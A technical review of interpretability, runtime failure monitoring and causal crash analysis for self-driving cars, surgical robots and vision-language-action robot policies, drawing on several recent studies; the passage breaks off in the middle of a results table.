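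In the cyclist tests, emergency braking hid the fact that the planner was on a collision course. The sign of trouble was that the concept "close to cyclist" never reached 1%. The researchers had asked the driver to switch on self-driving at whatever approach speed felt safe. Over repeated runs, the driver noticed the low reading and began to switch it on at lower speeds. Later analysis supported this caution, finding that the perception module had detected the cyclist but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists.

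A reading of under 1% could not have established all this alone. The classifier's average recall is 77%, so it misses many concepts that are present, and a planner can avoid a cyclist that its concept layer does not identify. Kenny and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the weak signal, including too few cyclists in the training scenes and a poorly chosen training objective. The display gave the driver a reason to slow down and led the engineers to examine the planner's inputs, which is how they found the cause.

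### Whether the display corrects people's beliefs

The preprint reports an online study in which 120 participants followed simulated versions of the three track situations from the driver's position. One group received CW-Net's explanation of each stop, and the control group received a generic explanation of similar length. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net and 5.46 in the control group.

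The difference is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. Ratings varied nearly twice as much among people who saw the concepts (a standard deviation of 1.63 against 0.89), so some of them were probably much less convinced than others. The study measured whether people abandon a wrong belief after receiving a better one, and did not ask them to predict anything.

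The choice of situations also limits the result. Kenny and colleagues present all three as cases where the explanations helped, so no participant saw a misleading concept, although a classifier with 23% precision would produce many in ordinary driving. People who learn to trust the display because it was right about the cone may trust it just as much when it is wrong. A study would have to include such cases to find out.

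The Rundown describes two different studies in the *Nature* version. One had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other kept 99 participants after attention checks and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, a harder baseline to beat than a generic explanation. Participants predicted the vehicle's behaviour better with the concept explanations, including during surprising events. This goes beyond the preprint, whose main question was about belief.

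The 99-person study used recordings of a human driving on public roads, so the concept values described the judgement of a planner that was not controlling the car. Good predictions under these conditions show that the concepts carry useful information about traffic, but they are weaker evidence that people can anticipate a planner's own mistakes. The three track cases are more relevant to that question.

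According to The Rundown, CW-Net's project page calls the system a proof of concept, tested in a limited set of scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a display for ordinary use would have to avoid distracting them. Nobody has shown that CW-Net reduces crashes. Tomov adds that the planner was an earlier, experimental one. Its notable gaps made it a good subject for explanations, so it is a poor guide to how often a current robotaxi would need them.

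### How much of the driving the concepts explain

Tomov claims that "if the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The formula supports part of this claim. R′ takes only the concept values as input, so any difference between two candidates' scores must come from them. There is no such guarantee when a program infers the planner's reasons from observing it.

But the concepts only affect which of the generator's proposed trajectories is selected, so CW-Net explains only that selection. If every candidate slows down, the car will slow down whatever the concepts are. The car's safety systems can also override the selected trajectory, as they did beside the cyclist.

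The labels may also be incomplete. People gave a unit the name "approaching stopped vehicle", and training encourages the unit to match that name but does not prevent it from responding to other things. Some units must respond to the candidate trajectories as well as the scene, because all the candidates share the same street, parked cars and cyclists. If every concept value depended on the scene alone, all the candidates would get the same values and scores, and the planner would have no basis for choosing between them.

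For some concepts this is natural, since a car that stops early approaches a stopped vehicle less closely than one that carries on. But a unit can also carry information that has little to do with its label, a problem called leakage. The test results give some reason to suspect leakage here. If most "approaching stopped vehicle" detections were false, a planner that braked for every one would brake constantly, yet the driving scores barely changed. R′ has probably learned to use small differences in the values that a reader of the dashboard would not associate with the concept's name. Imprecise labels could explain some of the discrepancy, but probably not all of it.

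Imitation learning could plausibly cause one kind of leakage. A car's recent speed and acceleration are good predictors of what a human driver will do next, because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. A network that relies on these signals does well when engineers compare it with recordings of human driving. On the road, it can turn a small error into a large one, because each action changes the speed and acceleration it uses to choose the next. A stopped-vehicle unit might come to rely on the same signals, since drivers who approach stopped vehicles are usually slowing down. It would then be active during braking whether or not there was a vehicle ahead, and a correlation between the concept and braking would partly reflect the braking itself.

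Engineers can check in simulation whether a unit responds to the concept it is named for. They could keep the car's speed history fixed while adding and removing the stopped vehicle, then keep the vehicle fixed while changing the speed history. An accurately labeled unit should respond strongly to the vehicle and only weakly to the history. A unit called "close to cyclist" should react when a cyclist replaces a pedestrian at the same spot. Engineers would have to repeat these tests for each concept and in many settings, because a unit can be reliable in daylight traffic but respond to something else in the rain.

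The list of concepts is also fixed in advance. If a planner relies on wet road markings that are not on the list, their influence must pass through units named for other concepts. Researchers can look for unlisted concepts with sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into many simpler signals, but they still have to work out what each signal means.

CW-Net is therefore partly interpretable. A crash investigator can establish which concept values determined the choice between two trajectories, and check by repeating the arithmetic. But the investigator cannot assume that a concept's name describes what was on the road, or even everything its unit responds to. For the car that slowed to 25 km/h in the rain, a strong stopped-vehicle signal would be a good lead, but the investigator would still need the radar record to establish whether a vehicle was there.

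### Plain-language instructions in surgery

A surgical scene is harder to divide into a fixed list of concepts because tissue shifts and folds as the instruments pull on it. SRT-H, the gallbladder surgery policy by Kim and colleagues, instead uses a readable instruction to connect two learned policies. The high-level policy generates this short instruction in ordinary language from camera images. The low-level policy turns the instruction and its own view of the tissue into instrument movements.

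An instruction either names the next step of the operation, such as placing a clip, or corrects a movement that is going wrong, for example by telling one arm to move left. After a slip, the high-level policy can use a correction to steer the instruments back, and the low-level policy has been trained on such recoveries.

A surgeon can correct the robot in the same way, by giving an instruction that replaces the high-level policy's. The surgeon does not need to understand joint angles or network layers, or take over the instruments. The trial on eight pig gallbladders is a weak test of whether a surgeon can intervene well, because nobody had to step in. The organs were also outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing.

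An instruction describes what the robot is about to attempt but, unlike a concept, gives the surgeon no reason for it. If the high-level policy outputs an instruction to clip the wrong duct, the text may look normal, and only someone watching the tissue will notice the mistake. The low-level policy also determines from its images exactly where to close the clip and how hard to pull, and the instruction includes neither.

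An advantage of giving a low-level policy text instructions is that researchers can test their effect directly. A researcher can freeze a situation, give the policy several different instructions and compare the movements. If the arm goes left when told to go left and right when told to go right, the wording controls the direction. If it makes the same movement whatever the instruction, the policy is following its images and the text has no effect. The test would be most informative when the instruction conflicts with the usual next step, because in routine situations the images alone may be enough to predict what comes next.

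### Driving models that write down a reason

Some driving models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo line and the language models for driving from the British company Wayve, generate a written reason as well as a trajectory. For example, a model might write that it is slowing because a van blocks the view of a crossing, and then produce the slower path. Written reasons can include things missing from any fixed list of concepts, and passengers can read them without training.

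Whether a stated reason is faithful depends on how the model uses it. In CW-Net, the input can affect the score only through the concepts. A model that writes before it acts can usually still use the camera images to compute the trajectory, so the text may influence the action without being necessary for it. The model could slow down because it recognised the hidden crossing, and write a correct sentence about it. It could also slow down because the car in front has slowed, and write the same sentence because similar images usually came with similar sentences in training.

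A driving policy's stated reasons may not be what determines its actions, and the training data make this a real concern. A recording of human driving contains steering and braking but no reasons, so a person or another model has to add them afterwards by looking at the scene. A network trained on these reasons learns to write what a sensible observer would write, but it learns to drive for those reasons only if training also ties the text to the movement.

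Kenny and colleagues cite *LingoQA*, Wayve's question-answering system for driving scenes, as an example of post-hoc explanation by a language model. Tomov makes the general criticism that natural-language explanations are understandable but may be inaccurate. Both have an interest in the comparison because they are promoting a rival method, but the architectural point holds regardless. It applies most strongly to models that comment on a decision already taken. If a model writes the text before deciding, the text may at least affect the decision.

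To find out whether a model's written reason affects its action, engineers need to change the reason and see whether the action changes. Measuring how often the two match is not enough, because a model that decides first and then describes its decision perfectly would score 100%. Engineers can replace "a van blocks the view of the crossing" with "the road is clear", leave the images unchanged and check whether the car still slows. If it does, the sentence was not what slowed it. If the car speeds up, the sentence does control the action, and a mistaken sentence could send the car past a van that is plainly visible in the camera images.

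Engineers can also change the scene and let the model write a new explanation, which tests whether the explanation and the action both depend on what was changed. Suppose the model says the car is slowing for a van. If engineers remove the van from the simulated street and both the explanation and the slowing disappear, then both depended on the van, though neither necessarily caused the other. If the explanation disappears but the car still slows, the stated reason was wrong.

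## Examining the inside of a trained neural policy

Most large robot policies have no concept layer, so to understand one, engineers have to examine the trained network itself. They can map which parts of an image affect its output, split its internal values into simpler signals, or overwrite those values while the robot runs. Much recent research concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The evidence comes mainly from video games and from robot arms that move household objects, often in simulation, so it applies only indirectly to cars and surgical robots.

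### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each region affects the network's output. A program can make one by blurring a small region, rerunning the network, recording how much the output changes, and repeating this across the image. Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or display the network's attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes to a later calculation.

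In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested the popular explanation that networks trained on Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, learn to aim at tunnels through the wall. Trained networks sometimes open such a tunnel, and a saliency map highlighted it, which seemed to confirm the explanation. The researchers mirrored the bricks so that the tunnel appeared on the other side. If the explanation were right, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel, but it did not, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle.

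Blurring creates images that the game could never produce, so the network's reaction to them may reveal little about normal play. A bright patch in a saliency map is also ambiguous, because the network might be responding to the tunnel, to the edge of a brick or to that part of the screen. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers, and only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

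Later researchers have mostly continued to use the maps for exploration. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual practice as making maps for one trained network in a few situations and interpreting them by eye. It identifies only two systematic, quantitative studies. One found that the maps of game-playing networks became more like human gaze as the networks improved. Some newer methods add a test. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) alters the highlighted regions and measures how strongly the chosen action depends on them, and *VLA-Trace* (2026) combines attention maps with experiments that disable attention connections.

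Such a test can show that a region matters, but not what the network has recognised there. If a map for the car that slowed in the rain highlighted a patch of wet road, a reviewer would know which part of the scene to change in a rerun, but would still not know whether the network had mistaken a reflection for a stopped vehicle.

### Splitting activations into features

Each layer of a neural network outputs a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a meaning of its own, because a network represents more quantities than a layer has numbers and therefore spreads each quantity over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths α₁ to αₘ, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x by adding up one fixed direction u for each feature, weighted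 by the feature's strength:

x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Engineers record activations from many robot runs and train both halves together, without labels, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features. Suppose a layer has only two activations, currently (3, 4), b is zero, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild the activations exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third does so alone with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours it. If that pattern appears whenever the gripper is about to close, the third feature becomes a signal for closing.

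Researchers name a feature in a language model by reading the texts that activate it. A robot policy outputs movements, so Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tie features to moments in a movement instead:

1. A program reduces the path of the robot's hand to the fewest points that straight lines can join without straying too far from the real path. The average run had between four and seven such points.
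2. It groups similar points from repeated runs of a task, using the camera images, the state of the arm and the progress of the run. It keeps only groups that occur in at least half of the runs.
3. It scores every feature by how closely its activity matches a spike, a rise or a fall at these moments.
4. The researchers switch off the top-scoring features one at a time and run the tasks again.

One experiment tested OpenVLA, an open-source model, on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Switching off a single feature chosen by the timing of its activity cut the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Switching off randomly chosen features made no difference, and switching off features with high average activity lowered the rate by only about four percentage points. The timing of a feature's activity therefore helped to identify the features that matter.

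The result was different for π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence. Its vision-language part processes the images and the instruction, and its action expert generates the movement. In the vision-language part, disrupting the top features from any ranking lowered success by no more than 2.8 points on average. Doing the same in the action expert brought success close to zero in most tests. Jin and colleagues interpret this as general sensitivity to disruption, not as evidence that the features stand for particular events.

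Switching off a feature can show that the robot needs it, but not what it means. Switching off features chosen for one task harmed other tasks about as much, and the researchers acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. A good statistical fit also doesn't show that an autoencoder preserves what the robot needs. In one OpenVLA layer, the autoencoder accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the activations, yet the robot failed every task when the rebuilt activations replaced the originals. OpenVLA picks each part of an action from 256 fixed values, so a small error can select the wrong value, and the errors add up.

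### Named features and steering

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) come closer to giving features reliable names. They start with a fixed list of concepts, including states such as "bowl grasped" and decisions such as "gripper closing next". A feature keeps its name only if, in runs not used to choose the name, the concept is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active. For OpenVLA, these runs included a new task.

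The researchers then held individual decision features at a high value while the simulated robot moved. In OpenVLA, this worked as expected from the features' names for 12 of 14 movement concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, holding a feature that reliably signalled movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions and maintain that the feature's name is correct. A feature can therefore predict a movement well without pushing the robot towards it.

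Researchers still disagree about how many features have a general meaning. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier study by Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. The rest responded only to a narrow set of runs or scenes. Ahmed's team attributes these low counts to the earlier method, which averaged all the activations for a camera frame before training the autoencoder and relied on people to name the features by inspection.

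Engineers can also change a policy's behaviour without an autoencoder. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose output is close to the model's internal code for words such as "fast" or "slow". They selected groups of these neurons by hand and fixed their activity at a constant value. In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones.

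Steering a feature can change a robot's behavior precisely without explaining much about how the policy works. Jin and colleagues amplified one π0.5 feature by half, and the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher while still succeeding in all 30 attempts. They had picked that feature at random, not because of its activity at any event. The experiment shows that the feature can change the height of a lift, but not that the policy normally uses it to set the height.

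### Copying activations between runs

In activation patching, researchers record a network's internal values, or activations, in one run and copy them into another. If the behaviour changes, the copied activations affect it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) applied this to whole robot tasks in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They recorded π0.5's activations while it performed task A, then gave it the scene and instruction for task B while replacing its activations with the recorded ones at every time step.

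The robot repeated the movement from task A in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes and completed task B in only 2.6%. Random values of the same size produced the task A movement no more often than chance, so disruption alone cannot explain the result. Two other models repeated the task A movement at similarly high rates, but the rate was only 57.0% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, a much smaller model.

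Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a physical arm. When they injected activations from a block-stacking run, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials, even though its instruction was to put a plush toy in a bowl. When they injected activations from the toy task during block-stacking trials, it went for the toy in 18 of 26. Without injected activations, it never performed the wrong task in 49 trials. The researchers then moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials with injection, the arm went to the object's old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up whatever was there.

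The researchers conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The injection experiments support a narrower conclusion, that the values in the action expert's last two layers specify a movement to particular places, not a general goal such as "pick up the toy". The researchers overwrote these two of the expert's 18 layers at all 50 positions that hold the coming movement, so little of the network remained to adapt the movement to the new scene. Even a policy that normally tracks objects well might have repeated the recording under these conditions, and without injection the same arm did go to the moved object.

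Changing the instruction is a better test of how the policy behaves when nobody alters its activations. The table gives success rates on LIBERO with the correct instruction and with no instruction. In the object tasks, the scene gives strong clues about what to do. The goal tasks share a scene, so the image alone does not identify the task.

| Model | Object tasks, correct instruction | Object tasks, no instruction | Goal tasks, correct instruction | Goal tasks, no instruction |
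|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

These models depend on the instruction mainly when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. SmolVLA is an exception, since it failed all 500 object episodes without an instruction. When π0.5 was instructed not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Yet a simple classifier could identify the kind of instruction from each model's internal values with over 99% accuracy. A network can therefore contain information that has little effect on the robot.

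A policy that reaches for where a cup usually stands has the same weakness as the car that slows for red shopfronts. Grant and colleagues cite benchmark results in which moving the objects slightly reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero and π0.5's to at most 38%. The π0.5 result on "do not" instructions matters most where people rely on words to stop or correct a robot, as a surgeon would with SRT-H. SRT-H has a different design and was trained on corrections, so the result may not apply to it, but a reviewer could run the same test.

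### Which words affect the movement

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined the effect of wording in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later NVIDIA model. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and changed only the instruction. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left", named an object that was not in the scene, or deleted the text. For selected layers, they then restored the values from the original run and measured

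effect of the layer = error with the layer restored − error without it

Here the error measures how far the model's prediction is from the demonstrated movement. Both models reacted strongly to a missing instruction and especially to reversed directions. They reacted much less to rewording, or even to an instruction that named an absent object. This fits the earlier evidence that the models often identify the object from the image.

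A reviewer can conclude that direction words affect the calculation, but not that the models understand them. The researchers compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so if "the left plate" became "the right plate", a model that correctly predicted a movement to the right would still be marked wrong. No robot carried out the predicted movements.

Exact patching needs a separate run for every layer, so Wulff and Cangelosi also tried attribution patching, a common shortcut that estimates the effects of all the layers at once from the gradient of the error. The estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the exact results for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.09 for π0.5. In several layers of π0.5, the estimated effect of reversed directions had the wrong sign. A reviewer who receives such estimates should therefore ask for exact patching on the same model.

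### The cost in robot trials

Saliency maps and the study of wording need only recorded data, and Wulff and Cangelosi ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor. Research takes much more work when the robot has to act to show what a change does. Jin and colleagues used 50 runs on each of 40 tasks, or 2,000 runs per model, just to collect activations. Their autoencoders for OpenVLA's last layer have roughly 2,600 active features for each set of ten tasks. Testing every feature with ten runs per task would take about 260,000 runs for each set, so they need a ranking to choose a handful.

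Grant and colleagues used more than 420,000 simulated runs and about 10,000 hours of processor time to compare six models. On the physical arm, their main injection experiment took 149 trials for one pair of tasks, and a reviewer would have to repeat it for other tasks and robots. Such trials can also endanger people nearby, because a badly chosen value can cause large movements, so Jin and colleagues limited how far they changed features on a real robot. For a car or a surgical robot, most of this testing would have to happen in simulation, and the reliability of the results would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

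### From features to decision rules

No published study appears to have extracted a decision rule from a vision-language-action model. Ahmed and colleagues come closest, because the states they named could serve as a rule's conditions and the decisions they named as its actions. But they used interventions only to test whether the decision features affect the robot's movement. They did not test whether "gripper near the bowl" activates "gripper closing next", and the two could occur together without one causing the other.

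Their system also passes its record of active features to a language model, which writes a short account of each failure. The accounts gave the correct type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. The researchers attribute this to a list of concepts that covers too few stages of a task. If they are right, a longer list may help, but a rule built from the current list would leave out conditions that matter.

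Single features may also be the wrong units for a rule. Grant and colleagues found that switching off one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) questions the common assumption that each concept corresponds to a single direction in the activations. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) points out that studies of internal features do not directly measure when a policy needs the camera or the instruction to complete its task. Measuring that requires changing those inputs while the robot runs.

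To establish even one rule, researchers could activate the "near the bowl" feature while the gripper is far away and check whether the policy decides to close the gripper, then suppress the feature when the gripper is close. They would have to do the same for combinations of features, write down the resulting rule and use it to predict the robot's actions in new scenes. A rule that predicted those actions correctly would still cover only one decision, and only within the range of scenes tested.

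## Detecting failures and finding their causes

Most methods for reading or probing a policy are used before deployment or after an incident. While the robot is running, engineers depend on a runtime monitor, a separate program that watches the policy and raises an alarm or hands over control when a run seems to be going wrong. An alarm rarely shows why the run failed. To find out, engineers can repeat the run in simulation with parts of the scene removed and check whether the failure still happens.

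### What a monitor measures

A monitor repeatedly calculates a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One common score measures how unfamiliar the robot's input is. Engineers store numerical summaries of camera images from successful runs, and the monitor calculates how far the current image's summary is from the closest stored ones.

Another score measures disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. The networks usually give similar answers where they had plenty of training data and different answers where they had little. If five networks output steering angles between 2 and 3 degrees, the training data probably cover the situation well. If the angles range from −10 to 15 degrees, the monitor should raise an alarm.

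Ensembles take more computation because engineers have to train and run every extra network. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) also cite earlier evidence that a network's estimates of its own uncertainty can get worse when conditions change, which is when a robot most needs them. The networks in an ensemble can also make the same mistake. Five networks trained on the same streets might all slow down unnecessarily beside red shopfronts, and a monitor that checks for disagreement would not raise an alarm.

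### Setting the alarm threshold

A low threshold causes false alarms and a high one misses failures. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps the rate of false alarms on successful runs below a chosen limit, α. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, use it in a monitor called FIDeL, which divides each camera image into regions and gives every region p its own threshold at every moment t of the task:

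threshold(p, t) = μ(p, t) + h × ρ(p, t)

Here μ is the average score at that place and time in successful runs, ρ reflects how much the score normally varies there, and h is a margin that applies everywhere. To find h, engineers take n further successful runs and note how far each one rises above the average at its worst point, in units of ρ. They sort these n values from smallest to largest and choose number k in the list, where

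k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Suppose nine runs give the invented values 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0, and the engineers accept false alarms in 20% of successful runs. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and h is the eighth value, 1.6. At a moment when the average score is 2 and ρ is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 2.8, so a score of 3 raises an alarm. If successful runs vary more at another moment, so that ρ is 1 while the average is still 2, the threshold rises to 3.6 and a score of 3 is too low to raise an alarm.

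The rule works because a tenth successful run, if it resembles the other nine, is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. Only two of those places are above 1.6, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 20%. This limit holds however the scores are distributed.

The guarantee requires the new run to come from the same conditions as the old ones. Mahato and Ren warn that it may not hold if conditions change, so engineers who set a threshold in dry weather can't rely on it in rain. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many failures the monitor will catch. The lowest false-alarm rate it can ensure depends on the number of runs. With nine runs that rate is 10%, and getting it down to 1% takes at least 99. FIDeL learns from at most a few dozen demonstrations and uses only part of them to find h, so its formal guarantee is necessarily loose.

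### Harmless surprises

An unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily dangerous. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a fly landing on the table, which changes the image but not the task. In *RoboMD*, a study of how robot-arm policies fail, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) stress that failures can also occur in situations like those in the training data. A monitor that measures only unfamiliarity will therefore raise false alarms and miss some failures in familiar situations.

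FIDeL adds a filter to deal with the flies:

1. Before deployment, a vision network turns each region of the demonstration images into a list of numbers. FIDeL stores the average and spread of these numbers for each moment of the task.
2. While the robot works, FIDeL finds the stored moment that best fits the current image, even if the robot is running faster or slower than in the demonstrations. The remaining mismatch is the score.
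3. If enough regions exceed their thresholds, FIDeL passes the case to a vision-language model. The model receives a description of the task, a demonstration image from the matching moment, the current image and a map of the suspicious regions.
4. The model decides whether the difference is harmless or a failure.

The BotFails dataset, built to test this, covers six domestic tasks, such as making coffee, and four industrial ones, such as measuring a voltage, all performed on a real robot arm. Some recordings contain harmless oddities, such as a person walking past in the background, and others contain failures, such as a spilled cup. People steered the arm by remote control throughout, so the failures are not those of a learned policy. A separate soldering test used a policy trained by imitation.

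Before filtering, FIDeL's scores separated normal from abnormal images with an AUROC of 70.5% on BotFails and 86.7% on the soldering task. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing would score 50%. The best competing method reached 65.2% and 82.6%.

With the filter, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of observations with a failure and correctly passed 74.8% of the rest, so about one in four observations without a failure still triggered an alarm. The filter also dismissed a few real failures. Rolland and colleagues report these rates just after discussing the soldering task, but don't say clearly which data the rates cover.

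FIDeL can't detect some mistakes. If a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong order, each image may still look like one from a demonstration. FIDeL also uses the demonstrations to define normal behavior, so it flags anything the demonstrators didn't do, and the vision-language model classifies it as harmless or not.

### Warnings from inside the policy

A monitor can also use the policy's internal activations. Mahato and Ren tried this with OpenVLA on five simulated household tasks. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a simple classifier on one layer's activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. In failed runs, the classifier separated these steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972.

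The comparison method was a variant of the ensemble that needs less computation. It feeds one network slightly shifted copies of the same image and measures how much its actions differ. It scored 0.496, no better than guessing. OpenVLA's actions were apparently no less stable just before it failed than at other times.

The classifier's result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained and tested it on runs with the same tasks and starting positions, and it may have learned to recognise those runs. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. They then set an alarm threshold that only 5% of scores from runs with unaltered images exceeded, but the monitor still raised 3.32 warnings per run on unaltered images. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since the policy failed in 43 of 100 such runs, but they would still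 interrupt a supervisor several times during a single household task.

Another difficulty is that robots often work in places their makers have never seen. In *AED* (short for adaptable error detection), Yeh, Hung and colleagues consider a home robot that a company trains in its own test rooms and a customer then teaches with a few demonstrations. Everything in the customer's kitchen is unfamiliar to the robot, so a monitor that detected only unfamiliarity would raise constant alarms. The researchers' monitor, PrObe, instead detects patterns in the policy's internal features and compares the robot's progress with the customer's demonstrations. To train it, they disrupted successful runs at critical moments, such as grasping, so they knew exactly when each error began.

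The evaluation of PrObe covered seven tasks, with 322 simulated environments for training and 153 new ones for testing. PrObe had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 21 combinations of task and policy. It was worse at detecting subtle errors, such as a drawer left slightly open.

Detecting errors did little to prevent failure in a small follow-up experiment, in which the robot paused when PrObe raised an alarm, moved its arm to a safe position and tried again. The success rate rose from 80.56% to 82.22%, with a reported variation of more than ten points either way, so the gain could easily be due to chance. With one of the rival monitors, it fell to 71.67%. Yeh and colleagues suggest that badly timed alarms can disrupt runs that would have succeeded.

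### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if harmful deviations are rare. Suppose a fleet of robots makes 1,000 deviations, of which 2% are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Of its 116 alarms, 98 would be false.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful deviations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
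| Harmless deviations | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| All deviations | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16%, are true. Catching every harmful deviation would add just two true alarms, so that share would barely change. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless deviations instead of 10%, there would be about 10 false alarms, and nearly two thirds of all alarms would be true. If FIDeL's reported rates carried over to this case, there would be about 17 true alarms and 247 false ones.

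The harm from a false alarm depends on what the robot does next. A patrol robot on an empty pavement can stop and wait for a person to look at the camera feed. A car that brakes for no reason in fast traffic may cause a crash, and a surgical robot that freezes while pulling on tissue may injure the patient. A buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's detection rate without also knowing the false-alarm rate, how often harmful deviations occur and what the robot does after an alarm.

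### Rerunning a crash with parts removed

A counterfactual test that removes one suspected cause can miss it if another cause would have been enough on its own. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, use the example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. Either match would have started the fire, so removing one doesn't prevent it, and by this test neither arsonist is a cause. Removing the traffic cone on the MIT and Motional test track has the same limitation as a test, because the cone and something else might each have been enough to stop the car.

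Actual causality is a mathematical theory of what caused a particular past event. Elimelech and colleagues apply it to a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. After a crash, they delete various combinations of obstacles and rerun the simulation, which requires no access to the network's internal workings. A rerun counts as the same failure only if the car hits the same obstacle, because deleting one obstacle may send the car into another. An explanation can include only obstacles that the car's sensor detected before the crash.

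A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, add the necessary explanation, a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original track prevents the crash. In symbols, let N be the set of all obstacles, and let C(S) be 1 if the original crash happens with only the obstacles in S on the track, and 0 otherwise. Then S is

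- a sufficient explanation if C(S) = 1 and no smaller set within S also reproduces the crash;
- a necessary explanation if C(N without S) = 0 and removing only some of the obstacles in S does not prevent the crash.

In the researchers' example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 together are enough to cause the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 from the full track therefore doesn't prevent the crash, since 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so they form a necessary explanation, although they could not cause the crash alone. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the crash, but this is hardly informative, since obstacle 6 is the one the car hits.

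Each kind of explanation has its own use. Engineers can check whether retraining has fixed the problem by keeping obstacles 3, 5 and 6, varying everything else and generating many new scenes that should cause the same crash. They need the necessary explanation to find the smallest change that would have avoided the crash.

Suppose a car slowed in the rain, and a reflection on the wet road and a parked van were each enough to make it slow down. An engineer who removed only the reflection would see the car slow as before and wrongly conclude that the car had not responded to the reflection.

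### What the search costs

Finding these sets takes many simulated runs. An exhaustive search tries every combination of the obstacles that the car detected, and each extra obstacle doubles the number of combinations. Elimelech and colleagues therefore rank the obstacles first. They delete random combinations, note which deletions prevent the crash, and give each obstacle a degree of responsibility:

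responsibility = 1 / (size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the obstacle)

An obstacle scores 1 if removing it alone prevents the crash. If two obstacles must both be removed, as with 1 and 3 in the example, each scores ½. The program then puts obstacles back on an empty track, starting with the most responsible, until the crash recurs. It can then search these obstacles for a smaller set that still causes the crash.

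The researchers compared the methods on 32 simulated crashes. The table gives the median number of runs per crash. The figures for both guided searches include 200 runs for the ranking.

| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive search | Guided search with last step | Guided search without last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 205 |
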